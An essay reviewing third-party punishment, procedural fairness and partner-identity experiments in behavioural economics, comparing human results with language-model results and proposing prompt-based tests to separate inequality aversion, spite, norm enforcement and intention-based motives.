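A responder who refuses a low offer may be taking revenge or defending her own share. The observer in the third-party punishment game has no share to defend and nothing to avenge, so researchers often treat her punishment as evidence that she wants to enforce a fairness norm.

Other motives are still possible, however. The observer may punish out of spite, or because she dislikes having less than the divider. She may want to impress anyone who learns of her choice. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* tests another explanation, that she punishes to protect herself because someone who mistreats a stranger might mistreat her next.

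### What observers paid in Zurich

Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, ran the standard experiment with students in Zurich. A dictator had 100 points and could pass up to 50 of them, in steps of 10, to a recipient who had none. An observer had 50 points and could spend them to reduce the dictator's points by three for each point spent. The instructions never used the word "punish". Before learning the dictator's choice, each of the 22 observers stated how much she would deduct for every possible transfer.

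At each transfer below 50, about 60% of observers deducted points from the dictator. When he passed nothing, they assigned 14 deduction points on average, which reduced his payoff by 42. The average deduction fell by about 2.8 points for every additional 10 he passed and was close to zero for an even split. A dictator who kept everything still ended up with 58 points on average, compared with about 50 for one who split evenly.

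An observer who simply dislikes inequality would produce much the same pattern. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, each point she spends while the divider is ahead of her changes her utility by *α* + *β*/2 − 1. If this is positive, she keeps spending until she and the divider have equal amounts, which takes 25 points when he passes nothing. If 60% of observers did this and the rest did nothing, average spending would be 15 points, compared with the 14 observed.

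A second experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher suggests that inequality aversion does not fully explain third-party punishment. Two players could each keep 10 points or pass them to the other, which tripled them. When both kept their points, 21% of observers punished, even though the players ended up with 25 points each and the observer had 40, so an inequality-averse observer would not punish. When only one player kept his points, 46% punished him. Only 4% punished players who had both passed their points, so general spite was rare.

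A third experiment measured how much more people punish when they have a personal stake. Recipients could punish either their own dictator or one from another group. For every 10 points by which a transfer fell short of half, they deducted about 4.5 points from their own dictator and 2.1 from the other one. About a quarter of those judging another group's dictator also deducted something from dictators who gave more than half. A punishment rate should therefore be compared with the rate for divisions that nobody would call stingy.

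### When observers can do something else

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, suspected that the standard game encourages punishment. The observer can do nothing except punish, other players learn what she did, and asking her about each transfer in turn hints that her answers should differ. Their experiment removed all three features at once. Students each had $5 and saw another player (secretly a computer) take either $4 or nothing from somebody else. In the next round, the students received a new $5 and met the same player without an audience. They could give him money, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for each dollar they removed from him.

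Of the 65 observers who saw the $4 being taken, 11 paid to remove any of the taker's money, and only two removed the $4 or more needed to cancel his gain. Of the 61 victims, 13 removed at least $4. Observers reported more envy of the taker than anger. Other observers, who started with $9, as much as the taker ended up with, were less envious but did not punish significantly either. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of the changes to the game made the difference.

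Other people only read a description of the game and said what they would do. As the observer, 16% of online participants and 6% of students said they would remove at least $4, compared with the 3% who did so in the real game. A language model always answers the hypothetical version, so its punishment rate is closer to a forecast than to a costly decision.

Observers also behave differently when they can help the victim. In one variant of the standard game, about 40% of observers both punished the dictator and compensated the recipient, 32% only compensated, and about 6% only punished. *Third-Party Sanctioning and Compensation Behavior* reports that observers of unfair bargains compensated victims rather than punishing perpetrators, but were willing to punish when they couldn't compensate. Van Doorn, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2018), in *An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation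 over punishment*, found a preference for compensation in six experiments, and changing the situation or the options hardly affected it. Compensating may also serve the observer's reputation. Dhaliwal (2021) points out that most research on punishment as a signal has compared punishing only with doing nothing, not with compensating.

An observer's choice between punishing the divider and compensating the recipient gives evidence about her inequality aversion. Suppose the divider has 100 points, the recipient none and the observer 50, and each point she spends either takes three from the divider or gives three to the recipient. Punishing is worth *α* + *β*/2 − 1 per point to her, and compensating is worth 2*β* − *α*/2 − 1. She therefore prefers to compensate whenever *β* is larger than *α*, which Fehr and Schmidt assume never happens. People's preference for compensation suggests either that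 this assumption is wrong for many observers or that they care about the total payoff, which compensation raises and punishment lowers.

### Language models as observers

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, gave the same 60 decisions to 1,017 people and four language models. In each decision, one of two players had divided 30 points they had earned together, in one of six ways from 15:15 to 20:10. The participant or model, acting as an observer with 10 points, could accept the division or pay a cost of 0 to 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. For people, a point was worth a hundredth of a yuan, so the highest cost was only 0.09 yuan. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, each time with the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one participant. Before and after choosing, people and models rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from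 −100 to 100.

The table shows each model's odds of punishing relative to people's, the correlation between pleasant feelings and punishing, and the influence of cost on the choice to punish. A negative influence means higher costs discouraged punishment.

| | Odds of punishing | Correlation with pleasant feelings | Influence of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | −0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | 11.7 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
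| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.9 | −0.62 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | −0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.8 | −0.10 | +0.14 |

(The published odds for DeepSeek-V3, 8.4, don't match the coefficient printed beside them, which implies a vastly larger number.)

People punished more as the division became less equal, and they punished less as the cost rose. The models mostly accepted 15:15 but punished 16:14 at a high rate, about as often as 20:10. Cost affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive.

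Liu and colleagues report that the models leaned towards punishing even small inequalities at high cost. Inequality aversion can't explain this pattern. An observer with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2 would pay up to 1 point to punish either an equal split or a 16:14 split, and up to 2 points to punish 20:10. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, no observer would pay 6 points or more to punish 16:14, however much she hates being behind. General spite doesn't fit either, because a spiteful observer would punish an equal split almost as readily as a 16:14 one.

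Liu and colleagues also ran the task without the emotion ratings, and both the models and a separate group of people punished less. Arithmetic questions in place of the ratings had no such effect on people. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to decide. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just rated a division at −80 tends to make a choice consistent with that rating. Running the arithmetic control on the models would have helped to test this, but they ran it only on people. Either way, questions about feelings raise the score, so a builder should leave them out or at least ask them after the choice.

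Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, gave nearly the same 60 decisions to five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 punished most and largely ignored the cost of punishing, while Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5 rarely punished. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 also punished often, and people's average was close to that of the two GPT models. Both GPT models accepted fair divisions and reliably punished unfair ones, and they punished very unfair divisions more often than people did. Llama 3 distinguished less between levels of unfairness and cost. Zhou and colleagues summarise their results as showing that the models are sensitive to unfairness and cost, which is true of some of the models but not of Qwen 2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.

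GPT-3.5 punished about as often as people did in this study, but far more often than people did in the study by Liu and colleagues. The studies gave the model different personal descriptions and compared it with different groups of people, so a model's punishment rate shouldn't be treated as a fixed property.

### Does reasoning weaken enforcement?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models that reason at length before answering with models from the same developers that don't. In their third-party game, all three players started with 100 points. One player took points from another, gaining 30 while the victim lost 50. The model, as the third player, could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker, or do nothing. In a second game, the model and a partner each decided, at the same time, whether to give 50 points to the other. The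 prompt then stated that the model had given the points and its partner had not, and the model could punish the partner on the same terms. The table shows how often each model punished in 100 trials.

| | As observer | As victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 13 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 59 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 81 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 90 |
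| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100 | 79 |

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduces norm enforcement. When the models acted as observers, this held for those from OpenAI and Google, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also punished more with reasoning switched on. The evidence that reasoning reduces giving is much more consistent, since all four reasoning models gave away less as dictators. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in 100 prisoner's dilemmas, in which the two players earn the most in total if each gives points to the other, but as an observer it punished the taker every time. Calculated selfishness would explain the lack of cooperation but not the punishment.

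Where reasoning reduced punishment, the model may have given more weight to the cost without giving less weight to the victim. The reasoning models in the study by Liu and colleagues were more sensitive to cost than the others, and closer to people. Li and Shirado used a single price, so their results can't show whether o1 gave more weight to the cost or less to the victim. Running o1 at prices of 0, 6 and 20 would help. If it nearly always punished at a price of 0, cost would be the likely reason it punished only 59% of the time.

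GPT-4o punished more as an observer than as a victim, the reverse of the human pattern. With these payoffs, any agent averse enough to inequality to punish as an observer would also punish as a victim, and so would a spiteful agent. GPT-4o must therefore have responded to something other than final payoffs. This may have been the wording, because a participant "took" points in the observer's prompt, whereas the partner only "didn't give" any in the victim's. Training may also have made the model reluctant to retaliate on its own behalf.

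### Enforcing a norm or applying a label

An observer who punishes unfair divisions no matter how many points it must give up might be enforcing a norm on principle, or it might be sorting divisions into "fair" and "unfair" and giving the response that goes with the label. When the observer is a language model playing for imaginary points, its willingness to give them up is weak evidence for either explanation.

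The models' insensitivity to the size of the violation is more informative. Wiping out the earnings of a divider who kept 16 of 30 points leaves the two players with 0 and 14, which is far less equal than the original 16:14 split. Someone who cared about how the two players fared would hesitate to do this and would be more willing to punish a 20:10 split. The models' behaviour fits a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment, and Liu and colleagues compare it to a "correct-answer" bias. The rule is impartial in that it applies to strangers, but it doesn't depend on how much harm anyone suffered.

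The players in these 60 decisions had earned the points together, but the task didn't specify how much each had contributed. A further test could add to the prompt that the divider solved 16 of the 30 problems and the other player 14. An observer that respects earned shares should then accept a 16:14 split, while one that treats every unequal split as unfair would still punish it.

### A test with the missing controls

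A builder can combine an equal split, a richer observer, a higher price and a compensation option in one small experiment. The basic prompt could read: "Player A had 100 tokens and passed 20 to Player B, who had none. You have 50 tokens. You may spend 5 tokens to remove 15 from A, spend 5 tokens to add 15 to B, or do nothing. Nobody will learn what you chose." The prompt should not include words such as "punish" and "unfair".

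The other versions change one number each. In the table, the inequality-averse agent has an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.6, and the spiteful agent subtracts half of each other player's payoff from its own. The norm enforcer will pay up to 10 tokens to punish a stingy divider.

| Agent | 80:20 | 50:50 | 80:20, observer has 100 | 80:20, either action costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
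| Inequality-averse | Removes | Nothing | Adds | Nothing |
| Spiteful | Removes | Removes | Removes | Nothing |
| Maximin | Adds | Nothing | Adds | Nothing |
| Norm enforcer | Removes | Nothing | Removes | Nothing |
| Punishes any unequal split | Removes | Nothing | Removes | Removes |

Only the price distinguishes the last two agents, and a model may ignore the price because its tokens are worthless. The builder should therefore add a 55:45 split at a price of 5. An enforcer that will pay less to punish smaller violations would leave that divider alone, while an agent that punishes any unequal split would still punish.

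## Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Most of the tests so far judge a division by what each player ends up with, but some things can't be divided. Suppose K and M both want a concert ticket that is worth 10 to each of them, and they toss a coin for it. Each can expect 5 on average before the toss, but afterwards one has 10 and the other has nothing. No division of the 10 leaves a larger gap, so a measure based on final payoffs gives the toss the worst possible score, the same as if someone had handed the ticket to K.

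Most people would probably call the toss fair because it gives K and M equal chances, even though it can't give them equal results. They may also care about the intention behind a division, which they infer from the other options the divider had. Two divisions with identical payoffs can therefore differ in fairness.

### Tossing a coin for one prize

Suppose a model tosses a coin to decide who gets the ticket in each of 100 separate conversations. If the researcher averages the payoffs first, K and M get about 5 each and the gap is close to zero. If she calculates the gap in each conversation and then averages, it is 10. A model that always favours K has a gap of 10 either way, so reporting both numbers distinguishes the two models. But a model that names K or M arbitrarily may also produce average payoffs of about 5 each, so the prompt has to offer the coin toss as an explicit option.

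Applying the Fehr–Schmidt formula to final payoffs can lead to the opposite choice from applying it to expected payoffs. Suppose K, who has an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.6, decides what happens to the ticket.

| K's choice | Final payoffs (K, M) | Value, using final payoffs | Value, using expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | 10, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin | 10, 0 or 0, 10 | −3 | 5 |
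| Tear it up | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give it to M | 0, 10 | −10 | −10 |

If K cares about final payoffs, she keeps the ticket and would rather tear it up than toss a coin for it, but if she cares about expected payoffs, she tosses. When only final payoffs matter to her, she values the toss at the average of keeping the ticket and giving it away, so she can never prefer it to both. A strict preference for the coin is therefore evidence that she cares about equal chances.

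A spectator who cares only about final payoffs may be indifferent between K, M and the coin, and may pick the coin arbitrarily. Charging for the coin solves this problem: "K and M both want this ticket. You have 5 tokens of your own. You can give the ticket to K, give it to M, or pay 1 token to toss a coin for it." The payoff-based rules in the earlier tests give no reason to pay. A model that does pay may want equal chances, or it may only want to avoid choosing between two people. A second version can separate these motives by replacing the coin with a die that favours K nine times in ten, because only an agent that wants to avoid choosing would still pay.

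### Accepting a fair draw in place of a fair split

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, tested whether people accept a fair lottery in place of an even split. In their variants of the ultimatum game, a proposer chose among ways to divide 2,000 pesetas, and responders said in advance which options they would accept. The rates below come from Cooper and Kagel's survey *Other Regarding Preferences* (2009).

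| What the proposer could offer instead of 1,800 for himself and 200 for the responder | Responders who refused the 200 |
|---|---|
| Only the reverse, 200 and 1,800 | 6% |
| The reverse, or 1,000 each | 41% |
| The reverse, or a 50:50 lottery between the two unequal divisions | 41% |

Only one of 32 responders refused the lottery, and none refused the even split. The low refusal rate for the lottery is weaker evidence of a preference for fair procedures than it looks, because responders decided before the draw, when the lottery was worth 1,000 to them on average. Even if the Fehr–Schmidt formula is applied to final payoffs, a responder refuses the lottery only if *α* + *β* is above 1.25.

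The change from 6% to 41% is much harder to explain with the formula. A responder who cares only about payoffs refuses 200 out of 2,000 if her *α* is above 1/8, whatever else the proposer could have done. But responders refused this offer 41% of the time when the proposer had passed up a fair lottery, the same rate as when he had passed up an even split.

A fair draw doesn't make every unequal result acceptable. In the experiment by Almås and colleagues, most spectators in both countries split the money equally even though a lottery had decided who got it. Unlike a concert ticket, the money could still be divided after the draw.

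The fairness of the draw also matters. In a working-paper version of their study, *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries* (2006), Bolton and colleagues report that people accepted a lopsided division more readily when an unbiased draw had produced it than when a biased one had. Inequality aversion can't explain the difference, because the payoffs are the same, and neither can anger at the proposer, because nobody chose the division. Bolton and colleagues concluded that no existing model of fairness captured their results.

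### The option the proposer gave up

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* compared four small ultimatum games that differed only in the proposer's second option. In every game, the proposer could offer a division with 8 points for himself and 2 for the responder. In one game the second option was also 8/2, so he had no choice.

| Second option | Responders who refused 8/2 | Proposers who offered 8/2 |
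|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | 31% |
| 2/8 | Between 9% and 44% | 73% |
| 8/2 | 18% | No choice |
| 10/0 | 9% | 100% |

Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, accepting 8/2 is worth 2 − 6*α* to the responder, so she should refuse it in all four games if her *α* is above 1/3 and accept it in all four if her *α* is lower. Yet estimating the share of people with an *α* above 1/3 from these games gives 44% in one and 9% in another. Any estimate of a language model's *α* from refusals has the same problem, because it depends on what the model assumes the proposer could have done.

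The researchers took the 18% who refused when the proposer had no choice as evidence of pure inequality aversion. Cooper and Kagel are less sure, because all 36 of Charness and Rabin's participants chose 800 for someone else and 200 for themselves over nothing for either. Cooper and Kagel suggest that some of the 18% may not have fully understood that the proposer had no choice. The results may also differ because Charness and Rabin's participants didn't know which role they would get.

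### Offers that nobody chose

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) varied whether an offer came from a proposer with a stake in the outcome, a neutral third party, or a computer that drew it at random. People accepted lower offers from the computer than from either of the other two sources, and their minimum acceptable offers did not differ significantly between the proposer and the neutral party.

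The neutral party had nothing to gain from a lopsided division, so responders can't have been punishing only greed. They may have objected to any person choosing to treat them badly. But refusing is an odd way to express this objection, since it hurts the other player, who had no part in the decision.

Blount's acceptance rates also depended heavily on the experimental procedure. In a second version, participants knew they would be responders and saw the distribution from which the offers came. The share who would accept $1 or less from a proposer with a stake in the split rose from just under 35% to over 60%, as Cooper and Kagel read her graphs. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (*Testing theories of fairness*, 2008) criticise the original comparison because participants facing a human proposer also had to decide as proposers themselves, while those facing the random device did not. In one condition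 the supposed proposers didn't exist, and some participants may have noticed this.

Their own experiment avoided these problems. Players A and B each started with 12 points. A could take up to 6 points from B, or give B up to 6, which the experimenter tripled. B could then reward A by transferring points one for one, or punish him by giving up 1 point for every 3 he lost. A chose the move for 33 of the B players, while for the other 23 an experimenter determined it by rolling two dice in front of B.

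The dice produced each move as often as people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, and all B players saw these frequencies. Otherwise, B players might have punished A because the dice seemed unfair, as the results on biased draws suggest.

| | A chose | Dice decided |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of B's response on A's income when A took 6 | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| Average effect when A gave 6 | +6.6 | +1.4 |
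| B players who never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |
| B players who rewarded giving or punished taking | 76% | 39% |

In a regression over all the moves, each additional point that A gave changed B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose the move and by 0.3 when dice determined it. About a quarter of the response remained when the move reflected no intention. This fraction might be too low, because B answered for every possible move in advance. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that people may get angry about a bad roll only when it happens.

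### How the models respond

These results show that the models of Fehr and Schmidt and of Bolton and Ockenfels are incomplete, because they predict the same response to a chosen move as to a rolled one. A model by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, which builds on earlier work by Matthew Rabin, has the opposite problem. It assumes that people reward or punish only kind or unkind intentions, so it predicts no reward or punishment after a rolled move.

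Falk and Fischbacher's model combines the two motives. A simplified version multiplies *α* by a factor *θ*, which is 1 if the proposer turned down a fairer option that he could reasonably have taken, and smaller if he had none. Accepting 8/2 is then worth 2 − 6*θα*. If *θ* is 0.3 when the proposer had no fairer option, a responder with an *α* of 1 values the offer at −4 when he passed up 5/5 and at 0.2 when he had no fairer option, so she refuses in the first case and accepts in the second. A responder with an *α* of 2 refuses in both cases. Setting *θ* to 1 everywhere gives the Fehr–Schmidt formula, and setting it to 0 when the proposer had no fairer option gives a model based on intentions alone.

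Levine's model explains the results differently. It assumes that people care less about those they believe to be spiteful, and responders can learn about a proposer's character when he passes up 5/5 but not when dice determine the offer. Under both approaches, researchers have to specify what counts as a fair alternative. Responders seldom refused 200 out of 2,000 pesetas when the proposer's only other option was to take the 200 himself, which suggests that they didn't expect him to make that sacrifice.

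Two other experiments that Cooper and Kagel describe are difficult for some of these models to explain. In one, by Kagel and Wolfe, a proposer divided $15 among three people, and a random draw then picked one of the other two as the responder. If the responder refused, the third person could receive a consolation prize. With a prize of $12, a responder who refused got far less than the third person, so the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts virtually no refusals. But responders refused 20% of offers, compared with 21% when there was no prize. They seem to have reacted to the proposer and ignored the third person.

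In the other experiment, by Bereby-Meyer and Niederle, the proposer had to divide $10 between the responder and a third person and got nothing whether or not the responder accepted. Responders refused less often than when the proposer could keep a share, but they still refused some offers of $3 or less. Models based on intentions alone don't predict these refusals, because the proposer had no selfish motive to punish.

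### A matching test for language models

Existing results for language models don't separate reactions to payoffs from reactions to the choices behind them. In the games that Yadav and colleagues ran, a proposer agent chose every offer. Araujo and Uhlig varied whether the other player was a human or an AI, but someone chose the offer in both cases. Neither study includes offers set by dice or a fixed rule.

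A test that does so can keep the payoffs the same and change only the explanation of where the offer came from. Every version would begin, "You and another player can share 100 tokens. If you accept the division below, you get 20 and they get 80. If you reject it, you both get nothing." One of the following explanations would come next:

- **Chosen over an even split.** "The other player could offer you 20 or 50, and chose 20. In earlier games, 3 out of 10 players chose 20."
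- **Chosen over nothing.** "The other player could offer you 20 or 0, and chose 20."
- **Fixed rule.** "The rules of this game allow only this division. The other player had no choice."
- **Matched die.** "A ten-sided die decided the division. You would get 20 on a roll of 1 to 3 and 50 on any other roll. It came up 2."
- **Fair die.** "A ten-sided die decided the division. You would get 20 on an odd roll and 80 on an even one. It came up 3."

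The first version includes the frequencies so that it matches the die, as in the experiment by Falk and colleagues. Repeating the test with offers of 10, 30 and 40 shows the model's threshold in each version. The table lists the offers that different agents refuse. It uses an *α* of 1 for agents that mind getting less than the other player, and a *θ* of 0.3 where there is no fairer option.

| Agent | Chosen over an even split | Chosen over nothing | Fixed rule | Matched die | Fair die |
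|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | None | None | None | None |
| Cares only about payoffs | Below 34 | Below 34 | Below 34 | Below 34 | Below 34 |
| Cares only about intentions | Below 34 | None | None | None | None |
| Cares about both | Below 34 | Below 19 | Below 19 | Below 19 | Below 19 |
| Accepts inequality only from equal chances | Below 34 | Below 34 | Below 34 | Below 34 | None |

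A spiteful agent with a *k* of 0.5 makes the same choices as the one that cares only about payoffs, so the test doesn't replace the money-burning questions.

Testing every combination of four offers, five explanations and five wordings ten times requires 1,000 conversations. In separate conversations, the researcher should ask whether the other player could have offered more, because a model that misses this will seem to ignore intentions. A physical die is a better random device than a computer program, because people may treat a program as a player. For example, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a human's.

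The answer format also matters. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment in which people punished a lie about their partner's intentions 56% of the time when they responded directly, but 28% of the time when they stated their response in advance. Asking a model for its response to every possible offer may therefore weaken its reaction to intentions, although this format is the closer match to the human rates for the 8/2 offers.

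Letting the model comment on the offer could also lower its refusal rate. In a study by Xiao and Houser, human responders refused 60% of offers of a fifth or less of the money when they could only accept or refuse, but 32% when they could also send the proposer a message. A language model can usually add a complaint to its answer, so one version of the test should allow only the word "accept" or "reject".

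## Human and machine partners

The other player in an economic game may be a person, a language model or a copy of the model being tested, but most prompts so far have described it only as "another player". People treat machines differently from other people, which affects the human results that researchers use as benchmarks. Models also choose differently depending on who they are told their partner is, which affects their scores.

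### How people respond to a machine's offer

Sanfey et al. (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 responders while they played for $10 a round. Each responder met ten people who would supposedly make one offer each, and also received ten offers from a computer. The researchers had fixed all the offers in advance, and both sets contained five even splits, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. Responders accepted every even split.

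| Offer | Refused from a person | Refused from a computer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 47% | 16% |
| $1 | 61% | 34% |

Sanfey et al. show the refusal rates for the computer's offers only in a graph. The percentages here correspond to 6 and 13 refusals out of 38, the counts that reproduce the paper's chi-squared statistics of 8.77 and 5.28. The 38 decisions behind each percentage came from only 19 people, so the statistics somewhat overstate the evidence.

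The lower refusal rates don't show that people consider a computer's lopsided offer fair. A computer that offers $2 has no use for the $8 it keeps, so refusing punishes nobody, much as in the impunity game. Responders may also have thought the computer intended nothing by its offer, as with the randomly drawn offers in Blount's experiment.

The situation differs when a machine plays on a person's behalf, because a refusal then costs that person money. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 study by Dvorak and colleagues in which responders demanded more when a language model made the offer. In their own two experiments, Niszczota and Antoniou measured norms instead of choices, using Krupka and Weber's ratings of appropriateness from −1 to 1.

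In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated every way a dictator could split £10. The dictator was either a person or a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. In the second, 1,505 people in the US rated refusing each possible offer in an ultimatum game. The table shows how ratings changed when a model replaced the person making the split.

| Other player's share, out of 10 | Rating of the dictator's split | Rating of a person's refusal |
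|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 |

Only differences of 0.1 or more in the table are statistically reliable. People rated the equal split the most appropriate choice for both kinds of dictator, but they rated it lower when a model made it. The same was true of eight of the 11 possible splits.

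People also thought it more acceptable overall to refuse a model's ultimatum offers than a person's, but the difference came from offers of more than half. There was no reliable difference for low offers, where one would expect resentment of machines to show. Turning down a generous offer from a person may seem rude, and people may worry less about being rude to a machine. A third group rated refusals that a model made on a person's behalf and judged them no less appropriate than a person's own, so people in this study didn't object to a machine enforcing a fair division.

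### The cost of an AI label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured how much money a machine partner would lose, which ratings of appropriateness don't show. They studied 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could settle the division without the third. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round and lost value steadily as the round went on. The groups stayed together for ten rounds.

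Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but everyone was human, and nobody knew their own label. Differences in earnings between the two labels must therefore come from how other players treated the label. The results for groups that contained both labels follow.

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Took part in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
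| Average earnings when part of it | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Opening offer from a Human-labelled player who faced one of each | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. About 71% of the gap came from worse terms and 29% from exclusion. The gap barely changed over the ten rounds and persisted in agreements that all three players accepted.

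Godazgar and colleagues can't tell whether participants expected an AI to settle for less or thought it deserved less. They told half of the groups that the AI players were independent agents, and the other half that the AI players were making decisions for people. If participants offered less because a machine has no use for money, the second description should have reduced the gap. The gap was £0.160 with independent agents and £0.148 with delegates, but the estimate is imprecise enough that describing the AI as a delegate could have removed about half of the gap.

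People don't treat machines worse in every game. In Anwar and Georgalos (2026), *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, mostly against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without chat, they cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds, and a single chat before each game raised this to 84%. When chat was allowed before every round, people playing the model cooperated about 8 percentage points more than people playing another person, though this difference was only marginally significant. No one played another person without chat, so the experiment can't show whether people would have treated a machine worse than a person in that condition.

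People also used different strategies with human and model partners, although they cooperated at similar rates. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Nobody seems to have used it against the model, where the most common strategy was to always cooperate. Since the model rarely defected first, the two strategies seldom led to different choices.

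### What models give to people and to other models

The dictator game is the simplest way to test whether a model favours one kind of partner, because the partner can't refuse the split. Johnson and Obradovich gave it to four OpenAI models in December 2022 (*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, 2023). The pot ranged from 10 to 1,000 tokens, which the researchers promised to buy from OpenAI to use the model's services. The recipient was one of the other three models, the experimenter or a charity.

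The researchers first checked whether each model would choose the largest payoff when nobody else was involved. Only the most capable, text-davinci-003, did so consistently, in 92% of its answers. This matters because a model that picks numbers haphazardly will also appear to give money away. The other three models usually gave 1% or less.

The median gift from text-davinci-003 was 32 to 36% of the pot when the recipient was another model, 24% when it was a charity and 22% when it was the experimenter. Johnson and Obradovich compare this to favouring one's own kin or group, but the recipients differed in more than whether they were human. The experimenter supplied the money and would keep the cash value of any tokens he received. He would use another model's tokens to run that model, so those gifts may have benefited him as well. The model could have given him less because he already had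 the money rather than because he was human.

Most of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested offered people more than AIs, but the responders in their study could refuse an offer, so the two results don't contradict each other.

When a model divides points between two others, its own payoff is not at stake either. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, but divided points about evenly when the researchers described the other group as human. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) attributes much of the apparent favouritism in such tasks to the fact that giving does not reduce the model's own payoff. When its researchers scripted a history in which the model's group had divided points equally, favouritism disappeared in all 15 models they tested. It reversed when the scripted history showed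 the group favouring the other group. These models were following their group's example, so a builder who sees favouritism should check what earlier choices the prompt contains.

### Playing against a copy

A model can also play against itself. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a public goods game, in which players put points into a common pot that grows and is then split equally, regardless of who contributed. Two models each received 10 points per round for 20 rounds. Every point in the pot became 1.6 points, so the contributor and the other player each got 0.8.

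GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. The researchers told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced a model with its own name. They also told the models to prioritise the common good, told them to maximise their own points, or gave them neither instruction. They then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, no request for reasons and no reminder of the opponent's name in each round.

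The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told it faced itself, in games where both models had the same instructions. The first number in each cell comes from the original experiment and the second from the reworded one.

| Model | Common good | No goal | Own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3, −0.5 | +0.5, +0.3 | +3.0, +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4, −0.3 | +0.5, +0.2 | +3.3, +0.5 |
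| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1, +0.4 | +0.2, −0.2 | +2.0, −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8, −0.1 | +0.1, −0.4 | +2.6, −0.6 |

In the original experiment, the name made cooperative models less generous and selfish models more generous. With the new wording, most of the effect disappeared, and for two of the selfish models it reversed. The reminders may have caused part of the original effect. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 counted the reminders up to the seventh and read them as emphasising competition.

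In a third experiment, each model actually played against three copies of itself. Under the common-good instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when it was told the others were copies, the opposite of the earlier result.

A model instructed to be selfish has a good reason to contribute when it faces a copy that it expects to make the same choice. It normally loses 0.2 points on each point it contributes, but if the copy matches that point, the two together return 1.6 points to it. This can explain the higher contributions under selfish instructions in the original experiment without assuming that models favor copies of themselves, but not the lower contributions under cooperative instructions. Long and Teplica are uncertain about the cause, since the models seldom mentioned their opponent's identity in their reasoning.

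Their comparison also changes two things at once, because "GPT-4o" both names the opponent and identifies it as the same model, while "another AI agent" does neither. A model might react to any named opponent. To isolate self-recognition, researchers would have to tell GPT-4o in some games that it faces itself and in others that it faces a different named model.

### Four explanations and their controls

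A model may give more to people than to machines because it predicts that people will refuse more offers, or because it treats machines as having no claim to money. It may also defer to people, or treat its own copies as a special case. Each explanation implies a different pattern when the researcher varies who the partner is and who receives the partner's tokens.

The basic prompt could read: "You have 100 tokens to divide with a partner, who has no say. You are playing for a person, who will receive the tokens you keep." The second sentence is necessary because a model whose own tokens benefit nobody has a good reason to give them all to a person. One of these descriptions then follows:

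- "Your partner is a person."
- "Your partner is a different AI model," followed by its name, "and is playing for a person, who will receive its tokens."
- The same different model, but "nobody will receive its tokens."
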